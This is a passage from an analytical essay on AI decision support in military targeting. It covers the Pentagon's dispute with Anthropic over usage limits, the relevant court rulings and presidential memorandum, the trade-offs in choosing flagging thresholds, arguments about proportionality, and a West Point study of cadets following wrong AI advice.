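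The same watchdog found that the office had too few people for related work on responsible AI. By February the office had filled only three of ten authorised posts in this area, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

The nearest public effort is MYSTIC DEPOT, a programme with a different aim. In March, under that name, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system to test AI products. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that officials want to test how models perform under hostile prompts and network failures, and to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness,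 Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks should break each mission into measurable tasks and use open models as a baseline. These tests would reveal much more about a targeting tool than a score for political balance, particularly if the tasks include files with a wrong or outdated record.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise calls for the Pentagon to run its own tests on specific missions and to continue them after the purchase. Continued testing matters because another primary criterion Hegseth set in the same strategy requires vendors to enable the military to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. A careful test of a new model against known targets could easily take longer, and Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers".

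The "any lawful use" clause prevents a vendor from forbidding a use that the law allows, but it does not change the law of armed conflict. A developer may want to forbid a use on moral grounds, or because its own tests show that the model makes too many mistakes there. Under the clause, the military can go ahead in either case, so it needs its own evidence that the model works. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* similarly argues that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

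### What a neutrality score says about a target

Suppose the Pentagon builds its benchmark from 500 prompt pairs on American politics. One model treats both sides alike in 490 of them and scores 98 per cent. Staff then use it to summarise the file on a suspected drone workshop. In an intercepted call, someone asks for "forty trays before dawn", and the model translates the word for baking trays as "launch racks". None of the 500 pairs tests that translation. A rival model that scores only 85 per cent, because it writes livelier speeches for one party, might translate the call correctly and so be the better purchase for this job. The score would not apply at all to a vision model that nominated the building from satellite pictures, because that model writes no speeches.

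Political slant can affect targeting through the words a language model chooses for armed groups on different sides. Its assessment of a foreign government's intentions may also depend on which newspapers were in its training data. Testers could check for such slant by changing only the ethnic or religious group of the people in an intelligence file and comparing the model's recommendations. If the model nominates a building as a target in one version but not the other, it has a serious fault. Questions about American taxes are a poor way to detect this kind of slant.

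A perfect result on a test of equal treatment would not show that a model is accurate. A model that nominated every building in town as a target would treat all groups alike, but it would also nominate civilian buildings such as bakeries. To measure accuracy, testers still need buildings whose contents they already know. They also need to choose the right details to swap when they test for equal treatment. Membership of the enemy's armed forces is a legitimate reason for a different recommendation, so a model that ignored it would be useless.

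### The dispute with Anthropic

The argument over usage limits became a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading models to deploy them on classified government networks. According to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the dispute began when the department insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and that Claude is not ready for safe use in either.

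On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Trump called the company "leftwing nut jobs", according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth then formally declared it a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

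Under Secretary Emil Michael defended the decision on CNBC in March. He argued that Claude has a "different policy preference" built into it and that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to Claude's "constitution", a set of rules in which Anthropic emphasises ethics and safety. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him as adding that it was "not the US Constitution".

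Michael was treating a limit on use as a kind of bias. But a refusal to steer an autonomous weapon is not a claim about what is inside a warehouse, so it cannot be inaccurate in the way a false picture of the Founding Fathers is. A model may refuse half the jobs an army gives it and still describe every building correctly, or accept every job and invent facts.

The Pentagon's better argument concerns dependability. A commander whose planning software refuses a lawful task during an operation cannot wait for lawyers to negotiate. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful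 uses.

Trump turned the concern into general policy with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

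Unlike M-26-04, NSPM-11 applies to national security systems. It does not use the word "objectivity". Its closest provision forbids agencies to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias", which again concerns political neutrality, and Trump does not explain how to measure such bias. The memorandum does define four technical qualities: reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, so testers can measure it once someone has specified the task and the acceptable error rate.

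Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An army has good reason to want this, but a steerable system still involves value judgements, since its rankings follow the aims of whoever steers it. Developers make models steerable by tuning them, so the administration is objecting to tuning for aims it considers wrong, and it reserves the choice of aims for itself. EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

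Two courts have reached different results on Anthropic, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". She held that the law in that case, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, does not cover a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

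Government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). If they are right, officials should also hesitate to certify any model as objective based on a model card and a few hundred prompts.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the reasoning. This second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did so when it trained restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive. The judges found that the department acted because of a contract term, not to punish the company for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned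 that the government could now blacklist any contractor for honestly enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

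The majority's reasoning did not depend on Claude's answers being slanted or false. Michael's public explanation has also changed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November interview in which Michael said that Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development. It also cites a CNBC report that US forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Some units apparently still found Claude's answers useful, regardless of what officials thought of the company's politics.

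### What vendors promise

In November 2025, before the ban, Anthropic tried to prove its neutrality by publicising Claude's political "even-handedness", which it says it has trained into the model since early 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims", according to Fortune (2025). The effort did not prevent the ban, and even a flawless result on political questions would not have met the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use.

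OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions". In the same statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it said that companies like OpenAI should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

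Two of these limits closely resemble the ones that Anthropic refused to give up. Even so, a Federal News Network commentary, *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), names OpenAI among the companies whose products the Pentagon is bringing onto its classified networks after the split with Anthropic. How the limits fit with "any lawful use" depends on the wording of the contracts and on who decides whether a disputed use is allowed. The ban on automated decisions may also leave much of targeting unrestricted, because the military can say that a person decided even when an officer approves each target nomination without checking it.

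Palantir similarly gives an assurance that people select and approve the targets. In these statements, neither company promises that its output is accurate or neutral. Both assign the decision to the customer, which is legally sensible but does not help the customer judge how far to trust a score of 0.87.

The Federal News Network commentary recommends models with open weights because the government can inspect them and run its own tests for bias. This access would make the military less dependent on vendors' descriptions, but it would not correct the military's own data, such as the outdated record of the clinic.

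Each party can easily deny responsibility for such a mistake. The developer can say it only supplied a general model, the company that built the platform can blame the data, and the officer can say the software presented the building as a barracks. Hegseth's strategy also lets the chief digital and AI office order the release of data over the objections of the unit that collected it, and Dalton asks who is responsible if someone later misuses an AI system trained on that data. Dalton also reads "any lawful use" as permission for contractors to use the data as they like. This is less convincing, because the clause appears in a paragraph about limits that vendors place on the military. But the question of responsibility remains, and a contract could answer part of it by naming who must correct a building's record, and how quickly, once someone learns that a clinic has moved in.

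## Arguments over whether a targeting recommendation can be neutral

Naming the person who must correct a building's record in a contract does not make a recommendation based on that record neutral. Lawyers and social scientists disagree about whether anything could. They often argue about different things, because "neutral" can mean unemotional, consistent or free of value judgements. One side is right that software has no emotions, and the other is right that somebody chose its training data.

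### The case for neutrality

Suppose a roadside bomb kills three soldiers, and the next morning a drone films two men digging beside the same road. The officer on duty knew the dead, and may see men planting a bomb where a calmer colleague would see farmers clearing a ditch. A program that compares the film with thousands of earlier ones gives the same score it would have given before the attack, even at four in the morning after a hundred other films.

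Software has further advantages that have little to do with emotion. A force can test a program on ten thousand old videos and count its mistakes before anyone relies on it, which is more testing than any officer could undergo. The force can also store the program's inputs and outputs, so investigators need not depend on a witness's memory. If investigators find a fault, engineers can correct every copy, while retraining a thousand officers takes years and works better on some than on others.

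This argument requires only that the program apply the same values to everyone and that people can examine those values, not that the program be free of them. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) makes the bolder prediction that wars fought with machines will one day be "more ethical and more humane" than wars fought by people. The lawyer Marta Bo has replied that the superior accuracy of autonomous weapons is "a dubious proposition", given how AI-enabled targeting has gone in current wars. Defenders of decision support do not need that prediction. Their argument requires software to be steadier than people only at the tasks it performs, since a person remains to supply what it lacks.

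Australia's Athena AI is a favourable example, because its makers designed it to prevent unlawful attacks. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, then alerts the operator that a person or object must not be attacked. The team began in 2018 and made "improved ethical decision making" one of its measures of success. A former military lawyer supplied scenarios about hard decisions made with little intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked with the engineers on how software might support the law, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework that the team reviews every six months.

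Athena AI leaves a record that an officer's hunch does not. Engineers can trace each of its models back to its training data, its settings and its results on footage not used in training. The operator sees the model's confidence and the probability of blast damage. A risk list names who must deal with each ethical risk and by when.

The published account does not show how well the system works. Bornstein works for the company that makes it, and most of the other authors work for the defence research centre that helped design its legal and ethical side. They give no error rates and no figure for the "minimal bias" they say remains after training and testing. In 2022 they described independent evaluation as work in progress.

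Athena AI's mistakes are also less dangerous than those of a program that nominates targets. If it mistakes a white shirt for a flag of surrender, the force loses a chance to attack. If it misses a real flag, the operator is no worse off than without the software, unless the operator has come to treat the absence of a warning as permission, so that nobody looks for the flag any more. The makers also had to settle questions that can't be answered by looking at a photograph, such as whether a man who drops his rifle but keeps walking has surrendered.

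### The judgements inside a recommendation

Lucy Suchman, who studies technology and war at Lancaster University, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) that claims of accuracy confuse hitting the chosen target with choosing a legitimate one. She thinks talk of precision hides the most important question, which is whether the target is legitimate. If a bakery is wrongly chosen as a target, a missile that lands within a metre of its aim point is more likely to destroy it than one that lands fifty metres away.

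The argument builds on Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, in which accuracy meant landing close to a known installation. In counterterrorism the enemy wears no uniform, so a force must first work out who the enemy is. Suchman cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of deaths in US strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 dead, the Bureau listed 52 as high-profile targets, 724 as civilians or children, and 2,565 as "other". The people listed as "other", three-quarters of the dead, were not necessarily civilians, but the record cannot show whether the strikes that killed them were precise in the sense of hitting the enemy.

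Those strikes came before Project Maven, so they cannot show whether AI makes identification better or worse. Suchman concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the problem. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence, because software that recognised a school or a clinic would improve the choice of target, not just the aim.

Still, somebody has to decide what the software looks for. Early in Project Maven, people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories that the Pentagon did not publish. Suchman asks what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project. A labeller can see a pickup in an overhead picture but not whom its owner supports, and has to infer that from the road it was on or a gun on the back, or guess. Labelling can also hide doubt. If two labellers mark a blurred figure as carrying a rifle, a third marks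 a shovel, and the team records only the majority view, the model is trained on a label that doesn't show the disagreement.

Membership of an armed group is often invisible, so programs use measurable proxies for it, which might include changing SIM cards every week or visiting a particular house. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but direct participation is hard to establish from the air. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains that under the ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, to count as direct participation an act must cause enough harm, cause it directly, and have a link to the fighting that depends heavily on the person's apparent intent. Vestner expects that states using AI will infer this intent from behaviour. Forces already do something similar in "signature strikes",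 which are attacks on people who fit a behavioural profile but whose identities are unknown. But a man who changes his SIM card every week may be hiding from drones or looking for cheaper calls.

Such a score also rests largely on what other people did. The legal researcher Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) that the law is concerned with the present status or activity of the person under scrutiny, whereas a predictive system draws on the past behaviour of others. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, adds that projecting past patterns forward can work for weather, which obeys physical laws, but is unreliable for societies. Some police software that forecast crime as if it were an earthquake was right less than 1 per cent of the time, and some pointed disproportionately to black neighbourhoods.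 The comparison with policing applies better to software that predicts where fighters will gather than to software that recognises tanks, since a tank looks the same whatever its crew intends.

### Choosing the threshold

Even when its labels and proxies are sound, a model returns a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a person is flagged as a fighter. In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 (2 per cent) are fighters. At a strict threshold, the software detects 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. At a looser threshold, it detects 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilians.

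| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 35% | 61% |

A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag 9,800 of the city's 980,000 civilians. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then civilians make up *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*] of the people flagged. A seller who quotes only *d* and *f* therefore leaves out *p*, which the buyer needs to calculate this share. In a quieter district, where 0.2 per cent of adults are fighters, the same software at the strict threshold would produce a list that is 85 per cent civilian.

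As with the drone workshops, overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The strict setting is 98.8 per cent accurate and the looser one 97 per cent, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate.

Moving to the looser threshold finds 1,000 more fighters and flags 19,600 more civilians. Choosing it means judging that finding one more fighter justifies putting about 20 more civilians under suspicion. Data can inform that judgment, for example by showing how many attacks an undetected fighter carries out or how often reviewers clear a civilian. But data cannot establish how much danger to civilians is acceptable for the sake of protecting soldiers. The law does not set a number either, since the 1977 protocol requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt but does not express doubt as a percentage.

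Reviewers can still remove flagged people from the list before a strike. If they clear 80 per cent of the flagged civilians and keep every fighter, 1,960 civilians remain on the list at the strict threshold and 5,880 at the looser one. At the looser threshold, they would also have to read 48,400 files instead of 27,800, so they would probably clear a smaller share of the civilians.

Human analysts also have to choose a threshold. An analyst who nominates people when "fairly sure" is applying one, but it may drop after a bad week, and nobody can look it up. A lawyer or commander can at least dispute a written number. However, changing that number affects the whole city at once and could put 19,600 more civilians on a list, which no single analyst could do in a bad week.

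### The decision-maker lawyers imagine

Writing down numerical thresholds may also change how people apply the law. Programmers cannot code "reasonable", so states that use AI must spell out what they mean by terms such as "definite military advantage". Vestner calls this the "objectivisation" of the law. The current legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do in good faith with the available information. Vestner expects statistical certainty at preset levels to replace it, and expects people to adopt the new standard in their own decisions.

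Attackers must not target a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, and they are supposed to use common sense to judge when a soldier is in that condition. A rule that protects anyone who needs medical help and commits no hostile act would be easier to teach and audit. But clear rules can still favour whoever writes them. A state could define "military advantage" precisely but very much in its own favour, then keep the definition secret.

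In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl explains why lawyers might welcome a machine. The treaty refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but barely describes them. According to Greipl, experts tend to imagine an ideal person who reasons without emotion or bias and stays in control of the technology. No real officer fits that description, while influential AI scientists and business leaders describe systems that overcome human bias and error. If the law calls for a perfectly rational decision-maker and a company appears to sell one, the officer begins to look like the less reliable choice.

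Greipl considers the appearance of neutrality false, and gives the example of a system that identifies threats from how people walk or behave. Its developers have to make assumptions about how civilians normally move. If the training data doesn't include disabled people with an unusual gait or an assistive device, the system may classify such a civilian as a threat. An officer who also finds the movement suspicious then takes the score as confirmation, although both judgments rest on the same idea of a normal body.

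The example is hypothetical, and soldiers also misread disabled people without software. A sentry might shoot a deaf man who keeps walking because he can't hear a shouted warning. Developers could add disabled people to the training data and measure the false alarms among them, which is easier than changing how every sentry in an army reacts. Greipl doubts that technical corrections are enough, and the example shows one reason, which is that someone must first notice that a group is missing. Greipl still believes that decision support could protect civilians, and mentions research on systems that help people notice and manage their own emotions.

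The ideal of a decision made without emotion or values may be weaker than Greipl suggests. Vestner describes the reasonable commander as a "relatively subjective" standard that leaves considerable room for judgement. If two reasonable commanders can lawfully reach different answers, the law does not require such a decision, and a machine that provided one would be a new kind of decision-maker that states had chosen to prefer, rather than an ideal form of the reasonable commander.

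### Weighing lives against military advantage

Proportionality leaves the most room for judgement. Taylor Woodcock, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, distinguishes software that supplies information for a proportionality decision from software that recommends a decision. A program can estimate that twelve people sleep in the flats beside the drone workshop. It would have to compare their deaths with the value of stopping the drones to call those deaths excessive, and no unit measures both. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) summarises Woodcock's conclusion that current systems cannot make the contextual, qualitative and value-laden judgements that proportionality requires.

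More training data would not obviously solve this. Suppose developers train a model on 5,000 proposed strikes that commanders approved or rejected. The model learns to score new strikes according to what those commanders accepted. If they accepted too many civilian deaths, the model will give high scores to strikes that kill too many civilians.

Woodcock also worries about software that only supplies information, because a commander may not be able to tell how it arrived at a figure or what it left out. A count of residents, for example, may omit a family who moved in yesterday. The objection is weaker here, since a human estimate may omit them too. Either way, the commander needs to know how old the count is and how far off it could be.

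Armed forces were turning judgements about proportionality into numbers long before they had AI. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that forces have used to decide how high up the chain of command a strike must go for approval. If the cut-off is ten and estimates can be wrong by five either way, a strike with an estimate of nine stays with the local commander and one with an estimate of eleven goes to a general, even though the difference is within the margin of error. Dorsey sees AI as the next step in this reliance on numbers. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), warns that over-reliance on AI models could make civilian harm seem normal.

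A cut-off for expected civilian deaths can protect civilians by stopping a hasty officer. It becomes dangerous when staff treat any number below it as lawful and stop asking whether the particular target justifies the expected deaths.

Another objection would hold even if machines followed the rules better than people. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets without requiring them, and so relies on people who are willing to do less than it allows. An enemy soldier hanging out washing behind the lines is a lawful target, but someone watching may decide to spare him. The article applies this argument mainly to autonomous weapons. Decision support leaves room for mercy as long as the reviewer sees the man and the washing line, not just a score. However, people who can be kinder than the rules can also be crueller, as the example of the officer who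 wanted revenge for the roadside bomb suggests.

### How small weaknesses combine

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating these systems as harmless aids. Their case study is Israel's reported use of them since October 2023. They argue that system errors, reviewers' cognitive biases and the speed of the process each weaken human oversight, and that these problems are most concerning when combined.

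An invented example shows how more recommendations and shorter reviews can combine to let more errors through. Software produces 100 recommendations a day, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewers spend an hour on each recommendation and catch eight of the errors, so two bad targets get through. The force then asks for 1,000 recommendations a day from the same software and staff, which leaves six minutes for each. Now 100 are wrong. If the hurried reviewers catch 20 of them, 80 bad targets get through. The number of bad targets has risen fortyfold and the number of recommendations tenfold, with no change in the software's accuracy.

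Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, use this kind of reasoning against people who ask whether AI would be desirable if it outperformed error-prone humans. In their view the question ignores that people and software produce the outcome together. They add a third influence to speed and scale, which they call cognitive outsourcing: a smooth interface, often written in ordinary language, filters what reviewers see and encourages them to accept it. Delay, they write, "is not inefficiency", because people use it to check, doubt and consider the law. (Their word for it is "friction".)

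Better software can also reduce the risk to civilians. If it gets only 2 recommendations in 100 wrong and the force keeps the one-hour review, the same reviewers let through about two bad targets every five days instead of two a day. The risk Dorsey and Bo identify depends on how a force uses the software. Their argument therefore shows that testing the software alone cannot establish that decisions will improve, but not that every force will make worse ones.

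### Explanations and trained judgement

Explainable AI, which aims to make a system show how it reached its output, is the most often proposed technical remedy for software whose workings users cannot follow. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, promised systems that could "explain their rationale, characterise their strengths and weaknesses", and show users how they would behave in future. Greipl quotes the promise as an example of the belief that technology can solve the problems it creates.

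*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why the promise is hard to keep. Some models are understandable in theory but too large for anyone to examine before developers replace them with a new version. Others are impossible to understand fully because the software worked out its own way of weighing the data during training.

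A partial explanation could still be useful. If the program attributes its score of 0.87 to lorries at night and a phone that once called a known fighter, the reviewer can find out whose phone it is. It might belong to a baker who was calling about the fighter's bread order. But if the phone record is two years out of date, the score may be wrong even if the explanation accurately describes how the program calculated it. Explaining why the score passed 0.85 also doesn't explain why the force chose 0.85 as the threshold.

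Wood, who also co-wrote *Stop Saying "AI"*, and Rebera put more faith in people. They want forces to train practical judgement, the ability to see what matters in a situation without working through a rule. In their example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer sees no weapon in the video and catches the mistake without needing to understand the model. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that can run out, which is a good reason to limit how many cases each reviewer handles.

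Their example is fairly easy, because a person can see that there is no weapon. When a system flags someone based on phone records, the video may show only a man walking to work. They also argue that these human abilities cannot be reduced to code, because developers would probably have coded them already if they could. This shows only that nobody has done it yet. Trained intuition is also hard to inspect, and the officer who saw bombers beside the road would have called his intuition experience.

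### Whether people do any better

Human analysts also rely on categories, proxies and thresholds, which they learned from teachers, colleagues and previous wars. Finding value judgements in a targeting system therefore refutes the claim that it has none, but does not show that the system is worse than the people it assists. A critic who argues that it is worse must identify some other difference between them.

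Programs also repeat their mistakes more consistently than human analysts do. In a hypothetical town with 50 bakeries, analysts might wrongly flag five in an average week, usually different ones each time, and a second analyst would often disagree with the first. A program that flags buildings with lorries at night might also wrongly flag five, but they would be the same five every week, and running it again would only confirm the result. Once someone notices the error, engineers can correct all five together.

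Another difference is who chooses the standard of proof. An analyst who sets a personal standard usually works for the commander who answers for the strike. A developer far away may set a default threshold, and the commander may not know that it was a choice. Recording the threshold helps only if the people responsible can see and change it. If the military keeps it secret, outsiders can't examine it any more than they can examine an officer's hunch.

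Some scholars would rather not compare AI with people. Greipl argues that asking which is better separates two things that always work together, and prefers to ask how people who use these systems can best uphold the law. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) reports a similar argument by Klaudia Klonowska and Woodcock, who find that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations, and that claims of AI's superiority help states justify large investments.

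They are right that nobody should compare a program on a test set with a soldier in a firefight. But an army deciding whether to buy a system still needs a comparison, and Greipl's preferred question is about a system it has already bought. The useful comparison is between a targeting staff using the software and the same staff working without it, given the same time and cases.

Theory can show that setting a threshold for flagging targets involves a value judgement, but it cannot show how many wrong flags a reviewer catches in six minutes, or whether the soldiers who would otherwise decide act more often from mercy than from revenge. It also cannot predict whether a reviewer who has been told the score is objective will still look for signs of civilians, such as a washing line.

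## Experiments and surveys on how people treat machine advice

Researchers could test whether reviewers look less carefully when told that a score is objective. They could give two groups the same files and scores, tell only one group that the scores are objective, and count the civilians each group fails to notice. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on targeting. Most published experiments test only whether people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. Participants make a choice, receive advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and choose again. Switching to a wrong answer on a machine's advice is evidence of automation bias, and ignoring correct advice may be evidence of algorithm aversion.

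### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The closest study so far comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the answers of 236 cadets on an aircraft identification test with those of 702 young members of the public in nine countries. The cadets took the test in May 2025, during a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and a little under half completed the test. The researchers took the public's answers from a 2022 survey that used the same test, keeping only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

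Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from a "team member" and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as "still undergoing testing". The researchers assigned all of this at random, including whether the advice was correct, so advisers with the better description were wrong as often as those with the worse one.

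| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier trials with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (model estimate for trials with wrong advice) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct (share of all easier trials with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
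| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials and the public in 143 of 1,592. Those totals include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. For the trials with wrong advice, they fitted a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and opinions of it. The model predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

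These figures still include people who had no correct answer to abandon, because their first answer was wrong and matched the AI's wrong advice. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, and half the advice was wrong, cadets abandoned a correct answer in about 10 per cent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and the public did so in about 35 per cent. These are rough estimates, since the real rounds were harder.

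The cadets did well by any of these measures, which counts against the assumption that soldiers will do whatever a machine recommends. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, meaning that it matches the quality of the advice more closely, and suggest that military education may explain this. But the public scored only 52 per cent in practice on a question with two possible answers, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

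The two groups also took the test three years apart, and many people gained experience with AI in between. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft was no easier in 2025 than in 2022. The groups differed in other ways too. For example, 72 per cent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. In the model, a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer errors, so the study gives little direct support for the idea that lessons about AI helped the cadets. The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which someone misses a threat because the software gave no warning.

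The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. However, they count every trial in which the AI was correct and the participant did not switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials, close to the reported 516. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

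Aversion to machine advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

### The effect of the words "extensive testing"

The result closest to the claim of objectivity concerns how the survey described the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it said that testing was still under way. These figures combine human and AI advisers. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference to the cadets, who switched 6.1 per cent of the time for people and 6.5 per cent for AI. (The study's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text,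 14 per cent rather than 6.5 for the cadets, so the gap between the two descriptions is more informative than the exact levels.)

Kahn and colleagues read this as good calibration. An adviser that has passed many tests usually deserves more trust, and the cadets responded to the testing while ignoring whether the adviser was a machine. On this reading, the cadets behaved as an army would want. The young public switched about equally often for both descriptions.

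But the cadets could not tell from the description whether a given piece of advice was correct. Suppose a cadet identifies 80 of 100 aircraft correctly before hearing from an adviser who is right half the time. The adviser will contradict 40 of the cadet's correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. A cadet who switches at random among those 50 cases is four times as likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one as the reverse, so a description that makes this cadet switch more often does more harm than good.

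Both readings fit the data. The cadets received no feedback in the real rounds, so they could not discover that the description was uninformative, and they had no reason to expect researchers to mislead them. Trusting the description was reasonable, but it left them vulnerable to anyone who calls a product well tested when it isn't. A single sentence, without an error rate or any other number, nearly doubled how often they switched, even though they otherwise resisted wrong advice better than the public did.

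"Extensively tested" is also a more useful claim than "objective", because a buyer can ask how many aircraft were in the test, who chose them and how many the software got wrong. "Objective" has too many meanings for the buyer to know which records to request. The cadets might have been just as impressed by "objective", or they might have ignored it because it doesn't refer to testing.

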